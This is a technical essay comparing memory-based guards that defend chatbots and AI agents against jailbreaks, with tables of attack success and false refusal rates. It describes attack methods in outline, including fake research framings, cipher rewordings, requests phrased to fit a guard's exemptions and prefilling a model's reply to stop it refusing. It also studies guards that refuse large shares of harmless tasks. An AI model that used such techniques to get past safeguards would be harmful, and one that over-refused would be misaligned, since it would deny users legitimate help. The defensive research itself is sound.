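*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of past attempts to handle harmful requests, but uses it to train a guard rather than consulting it when a request arrives. Each record contains the request, the guard's instructions to the target model, the response, a safety score and a note on how to improve.

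A small classifier first labels each request safe or unsafe. The guard, a model with 4 billion parameters, replaces an unsafe request with a summary of the task, a list of its risks and guidance on how to respond. Another model scores the target model's response from 1 to 10, with higher scores for safer answers. If the score is too low, the guard writes new instructions, using its failed attempts as input. During training, Li and colleagues pair better instructions with worse ones and fine-tune the guard to prefer the better ones.

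During testing, the guard stays fixed and can't access the library, so it receives earlier failures only from the request it is handling. The library also files its records under a hash of the request, a short code computed from the exact text. Changing one character normally produces a different hash, so searching by hash would find only exact repeats. EvoDefense is therefore a way of retraining a guard, even though the paper describes it as having an experience memory.

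The guard performed well on attacks it hadn't been trained on. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 HarmBench requests disguised with GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, using only Qwen-7B as the target. They then tested it on 320 other requests, other attacks and other models. With one attempt per request, the guard reduced the success rate of PAIR, which wasn't in the training set, from 26.6–53.8% to 5.9–9.1% across four open models. On Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 30.6% to 6.3%. A second attempt cut PAIR's success rate on Qwen-7B from 8.1% to 2.8%, and further attempts added little.

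The guard also lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate when the attack could adapt to it for up to 20 rounds, from 30.5% to 6.3% with Qwen-7B and from 45.3% to 11.3% with Mistral-7B. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, the share of answers preferred over an older model's fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. AlpacaEval doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble attacks.

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues likewise fine-tune a model to recognise the basic operations that attacks use to hide harmful intent. The model looks at the whole prompt first and then examines its parts. So a model can learn general knowledge of attack strategies through training instead of from a written rule, although a written rule is easier to correct.

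### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

The wording of a rule determines which requests it affects. The bookshop's rule about puzzles could easily have come out differently, because a model that has seen one failure can't be sure which details matter. Here are three rules that it might write after the first crossword:

| Condition for refusing | A crossword that reveals a novel's ending | A word search that reveals a film's ending | A crossword for a vocabulary lesson |
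|---|---|---|---|
| The request asks for a crossword | Refused | Answered | Refused |
| The request asks for a crossword that reveals a novel's ending | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| The request asks for a puzzle that reveals an ending | Refused | Refused | Answered |

All three rules would stop the attack that prompted them, so testing a new rule on that attack can't show which is best. The rule about crosswords in general blocks the teacher but misses the word search, because it is based on the puzzle's form rather than on what the puzzle reveals.

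Repeated revision can also broaden a rule. SafetyMem's instructions tell the model to change an existing rule when possible instead of adding one, which keeps the set small. A sample rule in those instructions, "Intent & Context Analysis", only checks whether a user wants to bypass security restrictions or do something illegal. A trained version that Wang and colleagues print also covers pseudoscience, "sensitive sociological discussions" and "controversial narratives". Each addition may have fixed a real mistake, but a sociology student's undisguised question could now match the rule. This broadening may partly explain why the rules caused so many false refusals without the patterns, and why false refusals rose in an experiment that revised the rules on more attacks.

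Work on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, suggests ways to limit when a rule applies. *AgentGuard* (2026) combines findings from 461 recorded failures by coding agents into 15 rules. The full rules include preconditions, exceptions and the evidence that the agent needs before it acts. Comparing many failures, rather than generalising from one, makes it easier to see which details recur, but a developer has to wait for more failures before writing the rule.

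*SafeCoEvo* (2026) takes a similar approach in its instructions to the model that writes its memory. If the evidence supports being both more useful and more cautious, the model should prefer a "narrowly conditioned lesson" that allows for both. It also must not assume that a guard was right to block an action just because it did, since a false alarm could then become a rule and cause more false alarms.

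Agents can over-generalise even without an attacker. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that turn a one-time request into a standing rule and apply it to tasks where it doesn't belong. The experiments used short, scripted sessions and tasks chosen to fall outside the memory's scope, so they don't show how often this happens in normal use. The paper proposes recording the task, the occasion and who gave permission with each memory. A defence memory could similarly record which attack led to each rule and why that request was harmful, so that a later reader could tell whether the same reason applied.

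As with stored refusals, testing harmless requests in the same form as the attack, such as a layered story about a picnic or an encrypted recipe, would show whether a rule is too broad. Hu and Hooi's published tests don't include any, because the questions in XSTest, MMLU and GSM8K have no elaborate disguise. Refusals rose to 9.6% on questions that didn't use the disguises in the memory, so the rate could be higher for harmless requests that do.

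## Pairing each block condition with a harmless counterpart

A guard given only conditions for blocking has no written reason to allow a similar harmless request. Hu and Hooi's system, for example, refused more of XSTest's harmless questions once its memory held rules. One remedy is to store each rule and its exception in the same entry, so the guard always reads them together.

### How a memory causes false refusals

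The design of *AGrail* (2025), a guard for AI agents, shows how false refusals can build up. For each action that an agent proposes, the guard uses its memory to write a checklist, works through the items and blocks the action if any item comes out unsafe. Suppose each of *n* checks wrongly fails a harmless action with probability *p*, and the checks make their mistakes independently. Then:

FRR = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

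With *p* = 2%, five checks would block 9.6% of harmless actions and 20 checks would block 33.2%. Real checks overlap, so their mistakes would add up more slowly, but an extra check can never unblock an action under this rule.

Choi and colleagues measured the effect by giving a guard built on Qwen3-8B several kinds of memory. The guard refused 4.3% of harmless requests on HarmBench without a memory and 13.7% with general rules that held only conditions for blocking. On AgentHarm, a public set of harmful and harmless tasks for agents, the rate rose from 14.3% to 27.3%. But the rules also reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 52.8% to 15.5%.

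Not every memory has this effect. When Choi and colleagues stored past requests and the guard's verdicts instead of rules, FRR on HarmBench fell to 1.9%, though ASR fell only to 42.4%. The stored requests probably included harmless ones that the guard had allowed, which would help it recognise others. RAD, which stores attacks, also refused few harmless requests in their tests. The false refusals seem to come mainly from general blocking conditions, which fit far more requests than a single stored attack does. SafetyMem's results also suggest this, because its rules caused many more false refusals when used without past cases.

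The size of the memory also affects how often a model refuses harmless tasks, though refusals don't rise steadily with it. In *SafeHarbor*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) added attacks to a memory in stages and tested Qwen2.5-7B on AgentHarm. The share of harmless tasks refused fell from 19.3% with 250 attacks to 8.0% with 1,000, then rose to 14.2% with 1,500 and stayed there with 2,000. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 attacks raised refusals of harmful tasks only from 88.6% to 89.2%. The percentages for harmless tasks fit AgentHarm's total of 176, so the rise from 8.0% to 14.2% is about 11 tasks, which is too few to show exactly where a memory becomes too large.

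### What a Membrane entry holds

Each entry in Membrane, the system by Choi and colleagues, pairs a condition for blocking a request with a condition for allowing one that looks like it. They print an entry that the system generated after an AutoDAN-Turbo attack on an agent. The underlying task was to find PhD students' websites and use personal details in emails telling the students their work was worthless, which the attack presented as a simulation for security research. The harmless counterpart was a request to find the same websites and send compliments.

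| Part of the entry | What it records | In this entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attack profile | The attack strategy, the action requested and the harm intended | Persuasion; using tools to gather and spread personal information; discouraging people through personal attacks |
| Conditions for blocking | Conditions that together justify a refusal | The request claims to be a research simulation, asks for hateful personal emails and uses details from websites to target people |
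| Conditions for allowing | Similar requests that should go through | The email compliments or encourages, and uses personal details in a positive way |
| Tool context, for agents only | The action, its target and when the action is safe | Sending email to students, which is safe if the request explicitly aims to encourage them |

The attack strategy comes from a fixed list of eight, which includes persuasion, role-play, encoding and splitting a request into parts, with "other" for anything else. The system names each entry after its strategy and a broad kind of harm, such as hate, instead of the exact topic, so one entry can cover many topics, as Hu and Hooi's rules do.

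The system learns from pairs of harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The guard judges both requests in a pair, and a language model uses the requests and the guard's verdicts to write or revise a memory entry. For the main tests, Choi and colleagues filled an empty memory this way and then froze it.

When a request arrives, the system embeds it and finds the 15 entries with the highest cosine similarity. A language model then checks whether each entry's strategy and conditions fit the request, and labels the entry "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". The guard normally receives up to five entries labeled "applies" or "maybe". If none clearly applies, the guard receives the five closest entries with their labels, so an irrelevant entry can still influence its decision. The guard then reads the request, the safety policy and the entries, and decides whether the request is safe.

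### A harmful and a harmless request through one entry

Suppose one user asks an agent to take part in a simulated study of unrestricted AI, in which it must find a local baker's website and email her that her cakes are disgusting and her family should be ashamed. Another user asks the agent to find the same website and email the baker to praise her cakes and mention her family's history in the trade. Both tasks involve searching the web, reading a personal website and emailing a stranger, so a search of the memory could return the entry about PhD students for either one.

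For the first request, the relevance check should label the entry "applies", because the strategy is the same even though the target is a baker. The request meets all three conditions for blocking and none of the conditions for allowing, so the guard should block it. The second request has no false research purpose and no hateful message. It also meets the condition in the tool context, and the guard's instructions are to allow a request that clearly meets such a condition, even if other features look suspicious.

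Without the conditions for allowing a request, the guard would still have grounds to allow the second one, but it would have to infer that using personal details to email a stranger can be harmless.

Some requests match neither the block condition nor its harmless counterpart. A customer who wants to complain to the baker about a stale loaf is neither encouraging her nor sending hate. Someone who asks for the hateful email without mentioning a simulation doesn't meet all the conditions for blocking. In both cases, the guard has to rely on the policy and its own judgement.

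The match between the two conditions also depends on the model that writes them. Another printed entry came from an attack that posed as academic research to ask where traffickers sell ivory. Its block condition covers any persuasive request for practical details of illegal activity, while its allow condition nearly copies the harmless counterpart, which is about where to photograph elephants legally in South Africa. A criminology student's question about how customs officers detect smuggled ivory might resemble what the block condition describes, and the allow condition would not cover it.

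### Results on chatbots

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on the same target model and prompts as RAD, and compared it with seven other guards.

| Attack | ASR with Membrane | FRR with Membrane | F1 with Membrane | Best F1 among other guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16.0% | 4.1% | 89.5% | 85.3% (GuardReasoner) |
| PAP | 22.3% | 6.1% | 85.0% | 79.3% (GuardReasoner) |
| TAP | 8.2% | 4.9% | 93.4% | 81.3% (RAD) |
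| ReNeLLM | 0.3% | 4.1% | 97.8% | 92.6% (RAD) |
| FlipAttack | 0.0% | 3.8% | 98.1% | 92.7% (GuardReasoner) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 20.5% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 86.5% (GuardReasoner) |

Membrane had the highest F1 on every attack. It beat RAD by stopping more attacks, since RAD refused slightly fewer harmless requests in five of the six tests. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, Membrane and GuardReasoner let through about the same share of attacks, but GuardReasoner refused 7.2% of harmless requests. FlipAttack could still succeed occasionally, since with 320 prompts the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs up to 1.2%.

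Llama Guard 3 refused exactly 3.4% of the harmless prompts in all six tests, which suggests that each test used the same undisguised prompts. In the four pairs that Choi and colleagues print, the harmful prompt is long and elaborate, while its harmless counterpart is a short, plain request. A guard could do well on such pairs by treating any disguise as a sign of harm. The FRR therefore doesn't show how often Membrane would refuse a harmless question written backwards or a harmless role-play.

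The results also depend on the model. With Qwen3-32B, Membrane let through at most 13.4% of the prompts from any attack, but with the smaller Qwen3-4B it let through 85.0% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. FRR stayed between 1.9% and 9.7% across the four other open models tested.

### Results on agents

AgentHarm is harder for a guard because the same tools can serve good and bad purposes. Choi and colleagues compared Membrane with two earlier guards with memories, AGrail and GuardAgent, on 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes a guard that consults its memory to plan a safety check, then writes and runs code for it. In that paper's own tests, the guard was over 98% accurate at controlling access in healthcare and over 83% accurate at enforcing safety rules for web agents.

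| Attack | GuardAgent, ASR / FRR | AGrail, ASR / FRR | Membrane, ASR / FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 10.8% / 52.3% | 50.0% / 31.3% | 44.3% / 7.4% |
| PAP | 35.8% / 52.3% | 55.7% / 29.0% | 53.2% / 14.0% |
| TAP | 8.5% / 52.3% | 39.8% / 27.8% | 26.3% / 8.9% |
| ReNeLLM | 31.3% / 52.8% | 34.1% / 31.8% | 11.9% / 9.7% |
| FlipAttack | 19.3% / 53.4% | 26.7% / 32.4% | 0.9% / 12.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 24.4% / 52.8% | 47.2% / 30.7% | 42.8% / 8.0% |

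Membrane did better than AGrail on both measures in every test, although the difference in ASR for PAP is small enough to be chance. GuardAgent let through far fewer PAIR, PAP, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo attacks than Membrane, but it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, which would make most agents useless. Membrane's F1 is higher on those four attacks, but a company whose agent can transfer money might consider a missed attack worse than a refused harmless task.

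GuardAgent also had a high refusal rate when Liu and colleagues ran it on AgentHarm with three other models, refusing 44.0% to 58.5% of harmless tasks. One model, GPT-4o, already refused 50.0% without a guard, but the other two refused none. GuardAgent is designed to turn a stated safety rule into code, so it may be less suited to judging whether a whole task is harmful.

Membrane refused fewer than half of the PAP attacks, giving an ASR of 53.2%. ASR counts every harmful task that the system doesn't refuse, whether or not the agent would have completed it. AgentHarm's grader also scores how fully each response meets the harmful request. Under PAP, the average score was 31.4% without a guard, 19.5% with Membrane and 16.7% with GuardAgent. This version of the test scores the model's description of the actions, so the results aren't direct evidence of what an agent would do with working tools.

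Membrane's low refusal rate on harmless AgentHarm tasks may not carry over to other models. With the four other open models, it refused between 11.4% and 47.7% of these tasks. The rate with the larger Qwen3-32B was among the highest, at 35.2% or more for every attack, although that model refused none of the tasks without Membrane.

### What each part contributes

Choi and colleagues removed parts of Membrane one at a time and averaged the results over the six attacks and the original, undisguised requests.

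| Version | HarmBench, ASR / FRR | AgentHarm, ASR / FRR |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.1% / 3.5% | 25.9% / 6.3% |
| Without the conditions for blocking and allowing | 10.2% / 5.8% | 19.4% / 20.5% |
| Without learning from pairs | 12.3% / 15.3% | 28.3% / 26.2% |
| Without the relevance check | 12.7% / 2.6% | 28.9% / 8.8% |
| Without the tool context | not applicable | 20.1% / 17.1% |

Learning from pairs mattered most. Without it, false refusals more than quadrupled on both test sets, and slightly more attacks got through. The harmless counterpart therefore seems to have helped the guard distinguish attacks from harmless requests, rather than only making it more lenient.

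The system needs harmless examples as well as a field for exceptions. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time. When they added allow conditions to one-sided rules, FRR fell only from 13.7% to 12.2% on HarmBench and rose from 27.3% to 29.3% on AgentHarm. Once the system learned from harmless counterparts, the rates fell to 3.7% and 13.2%, respectively. Without a real harmless request to work from, the model had little to put in the exceptions field.

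The full system's average FRR on AgentHarm is 6.3% in the removal test, 9.4% in the main results and 14.0% in the build-up test, which used a later version of the software. Changes measured within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests.

The relevance check mainly helps to stop attacks, but it is slow. Removing it cut the average delay on HarmBench from 12.9 to 2.3 seconds, lowered F1 only from 93.4% to 91.7%, and slightly reduced false refusals, so many chat services might do better without it.

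### Using an entry against a different attack

To test whether entries from one attack help against another, Choi and colleagues filled the memory using a single attack method, froze it and tested it on the others. The average F1 was 80.8% on HarmBench and 69.5% on AgentHarm, compared with 92.6% and 79.2% when the memory and the test used the same attack. The memory therefore kept 87% to 88% of its F1 when the attack changed. PAP was the hardest attack to transfer to, especially on AgentHarm, where entries from every other attack did relatively poorly against it.

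Keeping 88% of F1 overstates the memory's benefit, because a guard without any memory also scores well above zero. In the build-up test, the guard alone had an F1 of 60.5% on HarmBench and 71.5% on AgentHarm. The HarmBench entries clearly helped against other attacks, but on AgentHarm, the guard with transferred memory scored slightly below the guard alone. These two AgentHarm scores come from different tests and may not average over the same attacks, so they don't prove that the memory was useless, but they are no evidence that it helped.

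### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even a guard with low error rates can block mostly harmless requests if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks. The share of blocked requests that are harmless is:

FRR × (1 − π) / [FRR × (1 − π) + (1 − ASR) × π]

Take Membrane's result for ReNeLLM, with an ASR of 0.3% and an FRR of 4.1%, and suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack:

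0.041 × 0.999 / (0.041 × 0.999 + 0.997 × 0.001) = 0.0410 / 0.0420 ≈ 98%

Someone reviewing the blocked requests would read about 41 harmless ones for every attack. Stopping the last 0.3% of attacks would hardly change that ratio. FRR would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocked requests to be attacks. A system that stored every blocked request as a new attack would mostly store harmless requests.

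Membrane refused 9.1% of XSTest's harmless questions and 33.5% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench. Applying the second rate to all traffic would predict about 33,500 refusals in 100,000 requests. That estimate is too high if the test's harmless prompts look more like attacks than ordinary traffic does, as in the earlier example with RAD.

A more realistic estimate weights each kind of request by how common it is. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are as deceptive as those in OR-Bench-Hard, and the guard refuses only 0.1% of the rest. The overall FRR is then:

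0.01 × 0.335 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0043, or 0.43%

That is about 430 harmless refusals in 100,000 requests instead of about 4,100, and 81% of blocked requests would still be harmless. The 1% and 0.1% are assumptions, and a developer would need to measure both on real traffic. The HarmBench figure of 4.1% lies between the extremes because its harmless prompts cover subjects close to those of harmful requests but mostly look ordinary.

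The look-alike tests also give the clearest evidence that paired entries reduce false refusals. Adding the memory to the same guard cut refusals on XSTest from 16.0% to 9.1% and on OR-Bench-Hard from 56.9% to 33.5%. The guard blocked about 90% of XSTest's openly harmful questions with or without the memory. Llama Guard 3 was less restrictive than Membrane, refusing only 18.7% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, but it also blocked fewer of the openly harmful questions (82.0%).

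### Writing the exemptions in advance

Membrane needs a harmless counterpart for every attack it learns from. AgentHarm includes them, and Choi and colleagues had a large model write the ones for HarmBench. A live service would need another source of counterparts. Liu and colleagues' SafeHarbor avoids this problem by writing its entries before the agent goes into use.

The system starts with AgentAlign, a dataset of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless examples of agent tasks. A language model rewrites the harmful tasks to make them harder to recognise, for example by claiming authority or an educational purpose. For each harmful task, the system finds the three most similar harmless tasks. Qwen2.5-72B then writes a prohibition that covers the harmful task and an exemption that covers the harmless ones. If the new pair is close to an existing entry, the model merges them by keeping the more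 general prohibition and combining the exemptions.

During use, a small trained network scores how harmful a request looks, and a search finds the most similar harmless example. Similarity is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which equals 1 − *d*²/2 because the embeddings have length 1, where *d* is the distance between them. A request with a harm score below 0.2 and a similarity above 0.65 skips the remaining checks. With cautious settings like these, about a quarter of harmless requests skip them. For all other requests, a language model reads the retrieved prohibitions and exemptions and gives a verdict.

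Removing the exemptions had a similar effect to removing paired learning from Membrane. With Qwen2.5-7B on AgentHarm, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 9.1% to 25.0%, while refusals of harmful tasks rose only from 89.2% to 94.3%. Two teams using different models and data found that pairing block conditions with harmless counterparts prevents many false refusals.

But exemptions also let some attacks through. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, the retrieved rules cut its FRR from 42.3% to 12.0% but raised ASR from 1.4% to 9.1%. An attacker can word a request to fit an exemption. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a file of remote-login settings and back up the user's documents. The judge allows this partly because an exemption covers backup copies, but an intruder could send the same request. An attacker who can write the conditions for allowing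 requests can exploit them even more directly, which is why Choi and colleagues also tested Membrane with poisoned entries.

The judge's instructions probably account for some of SafeHarbor's low refusal rate. They describe the user as an authorised administrator and tell the judge to favour helpfulness in ambiguous cases. These instructions may suit an internal tool for developers, but they are risky for a public chatbot. If the judge received the same instructions in both versions, they don't explain the effect of removing the exemptions.

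On AgentHarm's undisguised tasks, Membrane with Qwen3-8B refused 86.4% of harmful tasks and 5.3% of harmless ones. SafeHarbor's rates with Qwen2.5-7B were close, at 89.2% and 9.1%. Because the models differ, these figures don't show which design is better. SafeHarbor refused 21.0% of harmless tasks with Mistral-8B but 5.6% with GPT-5.

Writing entries in advance gives a developer time to read every exemption before it can affect a user. But the exemptions can reflect only the harmless tasks in the dataset, so they don't protect legitimate uses that nobody collected. Membrane can respond to a false refusal by broadening an entry's conditions for allowing requests, provided it receives a signal that the refusal was a mistake.

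## Updating the memory during use and removing stale entries

Updating a memory during use requires finding out which decisions were wrong, then choosing what to change, writing the entry, checking it, and keeping out duplicates and excess entries. Each of these steps can fail, and some failures leave no trace in the memory.

### Detecting a failure

Hu and Hooi's system uses the same model to score each response for harmfulness and to run the other steps. In the Qwen2.5-7B tests, a small model therefore presumably grades its own answers. If it can't detect the harm in an encrypted answer, it gives a low score and the system writes no rule.

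The system writes no rule for a request that the labelling step marked as benign, even if the request has a high score. This excludes successful attacks that were mislabelled, but it also keeps out false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks and 10 of those succeed. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it reports about 100 false alarms alongside the 10 real successes. A labelling step that marks 95% of the harmless requests as benign would remove about 95 of the false alarms.

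The condition would also discard any attack that really succeeded but was marked as benign. Such attacks are probably common, because a request marked as benign triggers no rules. A developer could keep the condition and have a person review the discarded cases, which in this example would number at most 105 per 100,000 requests.

Choi and colleagues look for false refusals as well as successful attacks. In their live tests, a reviewer model from a different family than the guard judged each interaction without seeing the correct labels. Replacing its verdicts with the correct labels changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points for any attack on HarmBench, so detecting the guard's errors was not a serious obstacle there. However, half of the requests in those tests were attacks, and a reviewer's false alarms matter much more when attacks are rare.

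Wang and colleagues built SafetyMem's memory from prompts that already had correct labels, so its results do not measure detection. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. They also warn that reacting to failures may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. Reacting works better when misuse requires a long series of exchanges, or when attackers try a new jailbreak on minor requests first.

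### Deciding what to change

In Membrane, a language model chooses one of four actions after each pair of requests. The last column of this table gives a mistake that each action makes possible. Choi and colleagues don't report how often these mistakes occur.

| Action | When to choose it | Effect on the store | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | No retrieved entry covers the attack | Adds an entry | The search missed an existing entry, so the store gains a near-copy |
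| Revise | An entry covers the attack, but its conditions need sharpening | Overwrites the entry | The entry only looked relevant, and the new wording weakens it |
| Delete | An entry misled the guard | Removes the entry | The entry had stopped many other attacks |
| Skip | An entry already covers the attack well | None | The wording looks adequate, but the guard still doesn't act on it |

Whether the system should add a new entry or revise an old one depends on what the memory already covers as well as on what went wrong. After a successful attack, making an existing entry more precise may be enough. A false refusal may require a new entry if the one that caused it is unrelated to the harmless request. If the search returns nothing, the system must create an entry.

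The model that chooses the action receives the request, the guard's decision, the verdict and the retrieved entries. It doesn't receive a record of how often an entry has led to correct decisions, so it could delete a useful entry after one bad result. A developer could reduce this risk by storing a count of correct and incorrect decisions with each entry and deleting the entry only after several mistakes.

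Hu and Hooi's system and SafetyMem can both add and change rules, but neither has a step for deleting them. Hu and Hooi's system changes its rules only after a harmful answer, so blocking harmless requests never triggers a correction. SafetyMem also revises its rules after a false refusal, but only for the labelled prompts it uses to build the memory.

### Writing and checking the entry

A new entry can be too broad or too narrow, and in Membrane it takes effect immediately. A revision also replaces the old text, so a developer who wants to undo it must have kept a copy. It would be safer to run the new entry on recorded requests first and compare the decisions with and without it.

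Membrane's own checks are simpler and don't use a language model. Ordinary code confirms that the entry has the required fields, doesn't nearly duplicate another entry and fits within the size limit. These checks don't test whether the entry's conditions are right, so in the earlier bookshop example, a rule against all crosswords would pass.

After revising its rules, SafetyMem checks them against past cases and then retries the failed prompt. But in Wang and colleagues' published algorithm, if the verdict is still wrong on the last attempt, the system revises the rules once more and moves on without retrying the prompt.

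SafetyMem's memory was built from 858 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts, and with LLaMA3-8B the system takes about 2.75 seconds per prompt. Checking each revision of the memory against all 1,158 prompts, one at a time, would therefore take about 53 minutes. That is acceptable for a daily update but too slow after every failure, so a system could replay a small sample immediately and the full set overnight.

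### Removing duplicates and limiting size

Collections of jailbreaks are repetitive. Filtering removed 87% of the templates and prompts that Wang and colleagues had collected. Membrane rejects a new entry if the cosine similarity between its embedding and an existing entry's is above 0.85.

Two entries could describe the same attack in similar words and differ only in an exception that makes one of them correct. If the system submits the corrected version as a new entry, the duplicate check may reject it and leave the faulty one in place. Corrections therefore need to go through the revise action.

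Membrane holds at most 200 entries, and its check rejects new ones that exceed the limit. A full memory would therefore keep its old entries and accept no new ones until a deletion made room, which is a poor policy if attacks are changing. Hu and Hooi allow four rules per attack label but set no limit on the number of labels, so 50 labels could produce 200 rules. They found almost no difference in attack success between limits of two and four rules per label, but each test used only one attack method, which created little need for more rules.

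### Turning one sighting into many entries

A developer may see a new attack only once or twice before having to respond. Peng and colleagues therefore generate variants of the attack. They give Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct an observed jailbreak and a different harmful goal, then ask it to summarise the attack strategy before writing a new prompt in the same style. To stop the model from refusing, they write the beginning of its reply themselves. They made 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy, spread across many harmful goals.

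To measure the benefit, they gave each defence one observed jailbreak per strategy and varied the number of generated variants. The average attack success rate against their retrained filter, across original and modified attacks, fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with 1,000. The rate roughly halved for a simple classifier trained on embeddings and for text patterns written by a language model. The best evidence for variants therefore comes from training a filter, and a memory may gain less. Peng and colleagues' few-shot guard uses only five examples at a time, so 1,000 variants can improve the choice of those five but can't all affect its decision.

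Among generator models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the strongest cut the success rate of attacks on the retrained filter by about 40%, though the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger. The switch made little difference to the other defences.

SafetyMem in effect attacks its own memory by generating harder variants of the attacks it has blocked. A language model reads the stored patterns and rules and writes prompts to get around them, and the system checks that each new prompt keeps the original harmful intent. This can expose a gap before a real attacker finds it, but the variants are limited to what the model can come up with.

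In Wang and colleagues' removal test, these variants lowered the attack success rate by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model. They lowered false refusals more, by 3.8 to 6.5 points, which is surprising because every variant is harmful. This may be because harder attacks force the system to describe harmful intent more precisely instead of relying on suspicious wording, but the test doesn't establish that explanation.

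Generated variants also multiply mistakes. If the original "attack" was a false alarm, the store could gain hundreds of harmless prompts marked as harmful. A person should confirm that the original is an attack before the system generates variants from it, and each variant should link to the original so a developer can remove them together.

### How quickly a memory learns

Hu and Hooi sent attacks to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in batches of 20, starting with an empty memory. For all four attack methods, the attack success rate was near zero after the first batch. Without the memory, the attacks kept succeeding.

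The reported totals don't entirely fit this account. DeepInception succeeded 25.7% of the time on Gemini without a defence, so an unprotected first batch should contain about five successes, or 1% of the 520 prompts. The reported rate for the whole series is 0.1%, less than one success, even though the system started without rules and needs at least one failure to write one. Its own judge might have flagged a response that the separate scoring model considered safe, but the exact speed of learning on Gemini remains doubtful. The results for CodeChameleon on Qwen2.5-7B fit better, with about 7 successes in total compared with about 11 expected in an unprotected first batch. This suggests that the system learned within that batch.

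Membrane also gained most from its first examples. Choi and colleagues filled its memory with different numbers of pairs, each a harmful request and its harmless counterpart. On HarmBench, 7 pairs raised F1 by about 20 points, and 80 pairs raised it by 32.6. That test covered seven conditions, six attacks plus undisguised requests, so the first seven pairs may have included one example of each. On AgentHarm, the gain was 7.3 points with 8 pairs and 10.7 with 32. Membrane mostly used later examples of a known strategy to revise existing entries.

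These tests used attacks similar to those used to fill the memory. In a harder test, Choi and colleagues withheld one attack, filled the memory using the other five, and sent the withheld attack as live traffic. The guard judged each request before the system could learn from it, and no underlying task appeared twice. For each attack, the test used 320 harmful and 320 harmless requests from HarmBench and 176 of each from AgentHarm. The table shows the rates with the memory frozen, followed by the rates in the last part of the stream with learning on.

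| Withheld attack | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench FRR | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
| PAP | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| TAP | 15.9% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 3.6% | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |
| FlipAttack | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |
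| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8% → 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |

F1 improved by more than the margin of error in 11 of the 12 streams; in the other, PAIR on HarmBench, it rose by 0.4 points. The largest gain was for PAP on AgentHarm, where F1 rose from 41.0% to 73.2%, higher than the 60.5% that Membrane achieved against PAP in the main test. By the end of that stream, the system had processed up to 176 examples of PAP, more than the initial filling of the memory provides.

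False refusals rose in 11 of the 12 streams, and the increase was much larger on AgentHarm. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were attacks, the change for PAP on AgentHarm would mean stopping about 39 more attacks and refusing about 11,900 more harmless requests, or roughly 300 for each additional attack stopped. There would probably be fewer false refusals in real use because AgentHarm's harmless tasks resemble its harmful ones more than everyday requests do.

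The test also gave Membrane a harmless counterpart for every attack. Real users don't supply these, and Choi and colleagues leave generating them during live use to future work. Pairing was the most important part of the design in their removal test, so a live system with poor counterparts might learn to block the attack but also refuse many more harmless requests. The table gives only the rates at the end of each stream, so it leaves out most of the attacks that succeeded while the memory was still learning.

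### When attackers move on

An entry can be correct when the system writes it and become wrong or useless later. The tests by Choi et al., Hu and Hooi, and Wang et al. don't measure this. Each test sends the memory at most a few hundred requests, while the policy and models stay the same. Hu and Hooi acknowledge that whether a large memory stays consistent and efficient over a long period is an open question. The remedies below follow from how the systems work, but none of these three papers tests them on stale entries.

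The most familiar reason entries go stale is that attackers change their methods. Peng and colleagues imitated this by altering each attack after the defences had adapted to it. For example, they replaced the Caesar cipher with Morse code, and ReNeLLM's tables with paragraphs to complete. Text patterns and the embedding classifier lost much of their advantage against the altered attacks, while the few-shot guard, which reads retrieved examples, lost less. This suggests that a memory read by a language model goes out of date more slowly than a fixed filter, at least when the new attack is a variation on the old one.

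A developer would see this as fewer attacks matching an entry and more successful attacks matching none. Membrane files unfamiliar strategies under "other", and Choi and colleagues suggest considering a new category for a pattern that keeps appearing there.

A count of matches, or hits, also helps to decide when an entry has outlived its use. If a strategy still accounts for a share *q* of attacks, the probability of seeing none in *n* attacks is:

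(1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An entry with no hits in 300 recorded attacks therefore probably covers less than 1% of current attacks, provided the system would have recognised the strategy if it had appeared. The count should include only attacks, because an entry that matches only harmless requests is a reason for concern.

A low hit count is a weak reason to delete an entry permanently, because attackers may have abandoned a method only because the entry blocks it, and they could return to it once the entry is gone. Archiving the entry is safer. A developer can then run the archived attacks against the live system every month and restore the entry for any that succeed.

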